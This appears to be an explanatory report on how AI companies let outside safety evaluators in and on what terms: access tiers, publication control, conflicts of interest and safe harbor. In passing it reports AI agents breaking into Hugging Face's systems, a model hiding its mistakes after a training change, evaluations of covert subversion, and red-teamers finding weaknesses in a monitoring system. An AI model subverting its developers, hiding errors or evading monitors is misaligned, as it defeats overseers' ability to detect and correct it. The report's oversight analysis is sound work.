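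That choice depends on the size of the saving. If the method would reduce the cost of training by 1%, the team should probably publish, since catching concealment early is worth far more. If it might halve the cost, a delay of a few months would give the team time to consult an outside expert and run a cheap test. The four should decide together, because any one of them could otherwise publish the idea in a short post.

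None of these measures hides the idea from the four researchers. One who joined the nonprofit last month could take it to an AI company tomorrow. These measures let a group open its papers, tools and ordinary projects to strangers, but the group still has to decide whom to trust with a result before anyone has judged how dangerous it is.

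## Which outsiders do AI companies let in, and on what terms?

AI companies mostly let in a few organisations they choose, and they keep some control over what these outsiders see and publish. In late 2026, METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the best terms. Six of its staff had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators had much less, and the new arrangements did little for academics and independent researchers. Companies refuse access for several reasons, which justify different limits.

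### Four reasons to refuse

A company may restrict outsiders' access because it fears that a finding would help others build more capable AI (acceleration), or help someone attack or deceive people (misuse). It may fear that a visitor will steal a model or make it easier to steal. Or it may want to protect its profits and reputation. The table shows what evidence would support each explanation.

| Reason | Whom the company fears | What it needs to withhold | Evidence that this is the real reason |
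|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Any capable developer | Training methods and similar insights | It also holds back discoveries that would win it praise, and hesitates to use them itself |
| Misuse | Attackers | Working attacks and dangerous outputs | It shares them with vetted defenders, and publishes once a fix exists |
| Theft | Hackers, spies and dishonest visitors | Weights and the systems that store them | Its own staff follow similar rules, and visitors can still read documents and interview people |
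| Commercial or reputational interest | Rivals, customers, regulators and the press | Trade secrets and bad results | Good news gets out while equally sensitive bad news doesn't |

The reasons for withholding information are easy to confuse because several can apply to the same fact. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model began hiding its mistakes after the company changed how it rewarded the model in training. Describing the change might help a rival train a better model, which would concern anyone worried about acceleration or profits. The finding is also embarrassing, so the company could honestly cite the trade secret and still be glad to keep the finding private.

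One test of a company's terms is whether they restrict good and bad news equally. Suppose a report contains ten favourable and ten unfavourable findings, all equally technical, and the company removes one favourable finding and six unfavourable ones. If it had picked seven findings at random, at least six would be unfavourable only about 3% of the time. But bad news can be more hazardous, because a report that a safeguard failed may include the attack that defeated it. Fear of misuse would then justify removing the attack, but not the fact that the safeguard failed.

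Outsiders can rarely apply this test because they don't see what the company removed. An evaluator could help by publishing how many favourable and unfavourable findings the company cut, and the reason it gave for each.

### What company researchers may publish

Anthropic has said it does not regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It considers each release separately, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal information-hazard review for difficult cases. Unlike Conjecture, it does not appear to have published its procedure, so outsiders can't tell who conducts the review or how often it stops a paper.

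Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy. Some information relevant to safety could be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It does not list acceleration as a reason, though keeping training details from rivals would also prevent those details from speeding up the rest of the field. To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need to know what the company did with a discovery after withholding it. A company that immediately uses a secret training method in its next model is protecting an advantage, even if it also has other reasons for secrecy.

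Two former OpenAI staff described to Transformer a publication review that made it easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than claims about its dangers. That looks more like protecting the company's reputation than preventing acceleration, because a paper about either can reveal as much about training. However, these are only two people's accounts, and neither shows how many papers the company changed or stopped.

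In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said that reviewers had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and had blocked another about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. Someone close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said the company published them after giving developers a chance to fix the problem.

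If the employee was right, DeepMind suppressed bad news about its rival as well as about itself. Simply comparing good and bad news would not reveal this, because both decisions would have protected the company's relationships and reputation. The six-month embargo best fits a commercial motive. It gives the company time to put an idea into a product first, but someone who feared the idea's effect on AI progress would have no particular reason to release it after six months.

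### Faculty and METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as the first. Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

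According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays for Faculty's work but told reporters that governments or a shared fund should eventually pay for it. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's parent company, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. El Financiero's *Anthropic no se fía de su propia IA* (2026) reported that Accenture expected its work with important AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the following year. An alarming report from Faculty could therefore reduce demand for a product that Accenture helps to sell. Faculty's staff may be honest, but readers would have trouble telling whether a reassuring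 report had been softened to protect that business.

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, foundations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team can use company computers, office space and internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

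The company withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share the design, after internal approval, when an assessment needs it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the embedded team is cut off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects the company's secrets, but the six evaluators can't ask most of their usual colleagues to check their reasoning.

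Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, after narrow redactions that they can publicly dispute |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as in tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, started in the first tier, where it is reviewing the material on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

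The power to redact is much weaker than a veto, because METR can say publicly that a redaction was unreasonable, although it can't reveal the redacted text. If Anthropic removed a damaging finding by labeling it as model design, readers would at least learn that METR objected, but they would still have to decide whom to believe.

### The argument over who controls the reports

METR's terms may have been better than those Anthropic wanted two weeks earlier. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who told Reuters that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of those people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

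The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. They were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure could prevent a leak. But employees may speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague watches, and a ban on working at two companies would make it harder to compare their safety practices.

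Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

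Anthropic treats new evaluators differently from those it already knows, basing trust on acquaintance as safety groups often do. This is a sensible precaution against accidental leaks, since a new firm may not know which details are sensitive. But a right to approve the whole report lets Anthropic remove much more than those details.

Evaluators may also soften their reports without being told to. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's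 comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but acknowledged they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

That admission is useful because no contract would have revealed it. Even an evaluator with full legal freedom to publish needs the company's permission to return. METR also depends on this permission for its smaller studies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's assessment of the model Claude Opus 5.5 covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and that METR worked unpaid and let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

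### OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi collected and criticised the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, planned to send six people for four months. They would assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

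- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests did not bring it out.
- Models had not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo was to receive relevant code and training data, records of training runs, and the ability to question unfinished versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI could withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but promised not to withhold it merely because it looked bad. OpenAI also chose which employees Apollo could talk to, though Apollo could suggest names.

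The comparison of good and bad news shows why the promise about unfavourable material is needed, but a separate rule weakens that promise. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it can confirm it from the logs. If Apollo can't see the logs, OpenAI can decline to confirm the story, and Apollo can then say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken, but OpenAI will naturally be quicker to confirm remarks that make it look careful.

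In December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), its research head, Alex Meinke, said that in OpenAI's view the work extended only to a single part of how the company trained a single model. Researchers at another group, Nightingale, thought Apollo might now be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

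Narrow access matters most for the claim that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, because a rare event is easy to miss. If a model attempts it in one of every 10,000 sessions, someone who examines 5,000 typical sessions has a 39% chance of seeing an attempt, while someone who examines 50,000 has a 99% chance. Records from part of one model's training might contain no relevant sessions. Apollo could then truthfully report that it found no attempts, and a careless reader would take this as evidence that there were none.

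### The other three evaluators

METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic, where its role is close to an employee's. At OpenAI, it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and had also asked to examine internal incidents. METR's competence and discretion are the same at both companies, so they can't explain why the terms differ.

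Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The hope is to follow this with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the offer.

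According to thezvi, none of the four was to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and they had no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily discussion happens. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

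The three had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had reportedly dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, so they had inside knowledge and a personal dispute with the company. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell a visitor, even where the written terms allow them to talk.

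OpenAI may still treat the pilot as a first step. It has also let outsiders look for embarrassing problems and publish that they found some. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### Conflicts of interest

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people had signed it by the following month. The signatories wanted evaluators to have editorial control, the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and protection from retaliation, including secure funding. They also wanted companies to use several evaluators with different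 expertise and let them disclose their disagreements. They said any redactions should have a time limit and protect only certain interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.

The letter also said that an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have "other significant commercial business" with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Faculty's arrangement with Anthropic appears to break the rule on commercial business, because of Accenture's other work. Direct payment for the evaluation does not break the rule on payment, as long as the amount doesn't depend on what Faculty finds. But a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to please its customer even if the fee is fixed.

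METR meets the financial conditions, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Their objection is about friendship and shared opinions, which are hard to avoid in a small field. Evaluators need to understand frontier models, and many people who do have worked at AI companies or know people who still work there. Using several organisations with different connections would reduce the problem more than looking for one that has no connections.

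The deeper problem is that the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside a large bank because the bank understands its own risks better than outsiders can. Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away for writing a critical report. Critics compare private AI auditors to accounting firms, which have had similar conflicts of interest, and want governments to do the regulating.

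### How much do security risks justify?

Companies have good reasons to protect their models' weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that weights are valuable partly because training the most advanced commercial models has cost tens of millions of dollars. A thief could run a stolen model without the owner's monitoring and train it to ignore its safeguards. Giving outsiders early access can also reveal an unreleased model's abilities, its launch date or an embarrassing transcript, though keeping the last two private does not improve security.

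The risk of theft justifies some limits on outsiders much better than others. If a company makes evaluators use its own computers, records what they do and prevents them from copying weights, it can't cite theft of the model as a reason to keep them from interviewing staff or reading incident reports. A model's design is harder to protect because a visitor can remember it, so Anthropic's exception for architecture is easier to defend than OpenAI's restrictions on whom Apollo can talk to.

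Evaluators also add little to a risk that companies already accept. If 1,000 employees can see certain material, six visitors increase the number of people who could leak it by 0.6%. Visitors may be riskier than the average employee if they later visit a competitor, but employees also leave to work for competitors.

Charnock and co-authors argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators with limited access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. They distinguish how much of a model evaluators can access, what information they receive about it, and how long they have. Their three levels of access range from asking a model questions with minimal background information to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. They think technical measures and safeguards from other industries could probably control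 the added security risk of greater access.

Information about a model can matter as much as access to it. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, has argued that outsiders need training data to find out whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions might see perfect behaviour and not know that the developer had trained the model for the test. Similarly, someone assessing the danger of stolen weights can't learn what a thief could do with them by sending questions through the company's normal safeguards.

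### Who is still left out

Academics often can't accept a company's terms even when the company is willing to let them in. A doctoral student needs to publish, but in Anthropic's first tier the company could refuse permission to publish after a year of work. Someone in Transluce's position couldn't publish anything about a model that OpenAI never released. Academics also need other researchers to be able to repeat their experiments, which is rarely possible if the model, the data and some of the results have to stay at the company.

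Independent researchers face more practical obstacles. METR can pay its own staff, sign binding agreements as an organisation and separate one team from another, but someone working alone can do little of this. If six evaluators cost $200,000 a year each, a group that refuses company money has to raise $1.2 million a year elsewhere, and donors are more likely to fund an organisation that already has access.

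Researchers outside the companies can still test publicly available products, but the terms of service may forbid the tests. Someone who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions can look like an attacker, and the company may close their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that companies promise legal and technical protection to researchers who act in good faith, even if their results expose a company to criticism. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy and avoid harming them or disrupting the service.

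This protection would depend on how researchers behave, so they would not need a reference from anyone in the field. It would help most with research on misuse, since outsiders can find ways around a public model's safeguards without seeing its weights. It would not let them study unreleased models or what happens during training, where Apollo and METR expect to find some of the most important evidence. The open letter therefore called embedded evaluation a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

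METR's staff have said that companies' reluctance to share information limited outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity did. If that is still true, training more evaluators won't be enough to make companies share more. Anthropic's first tier would be the obvious place to admit researchers it doesn't know, because each project is narrow and exposes few secrets. But it is also the only tier in which Anthropic can block a report's publication, so researchers who still need to build a reputation would have the least freedom to publish their work.
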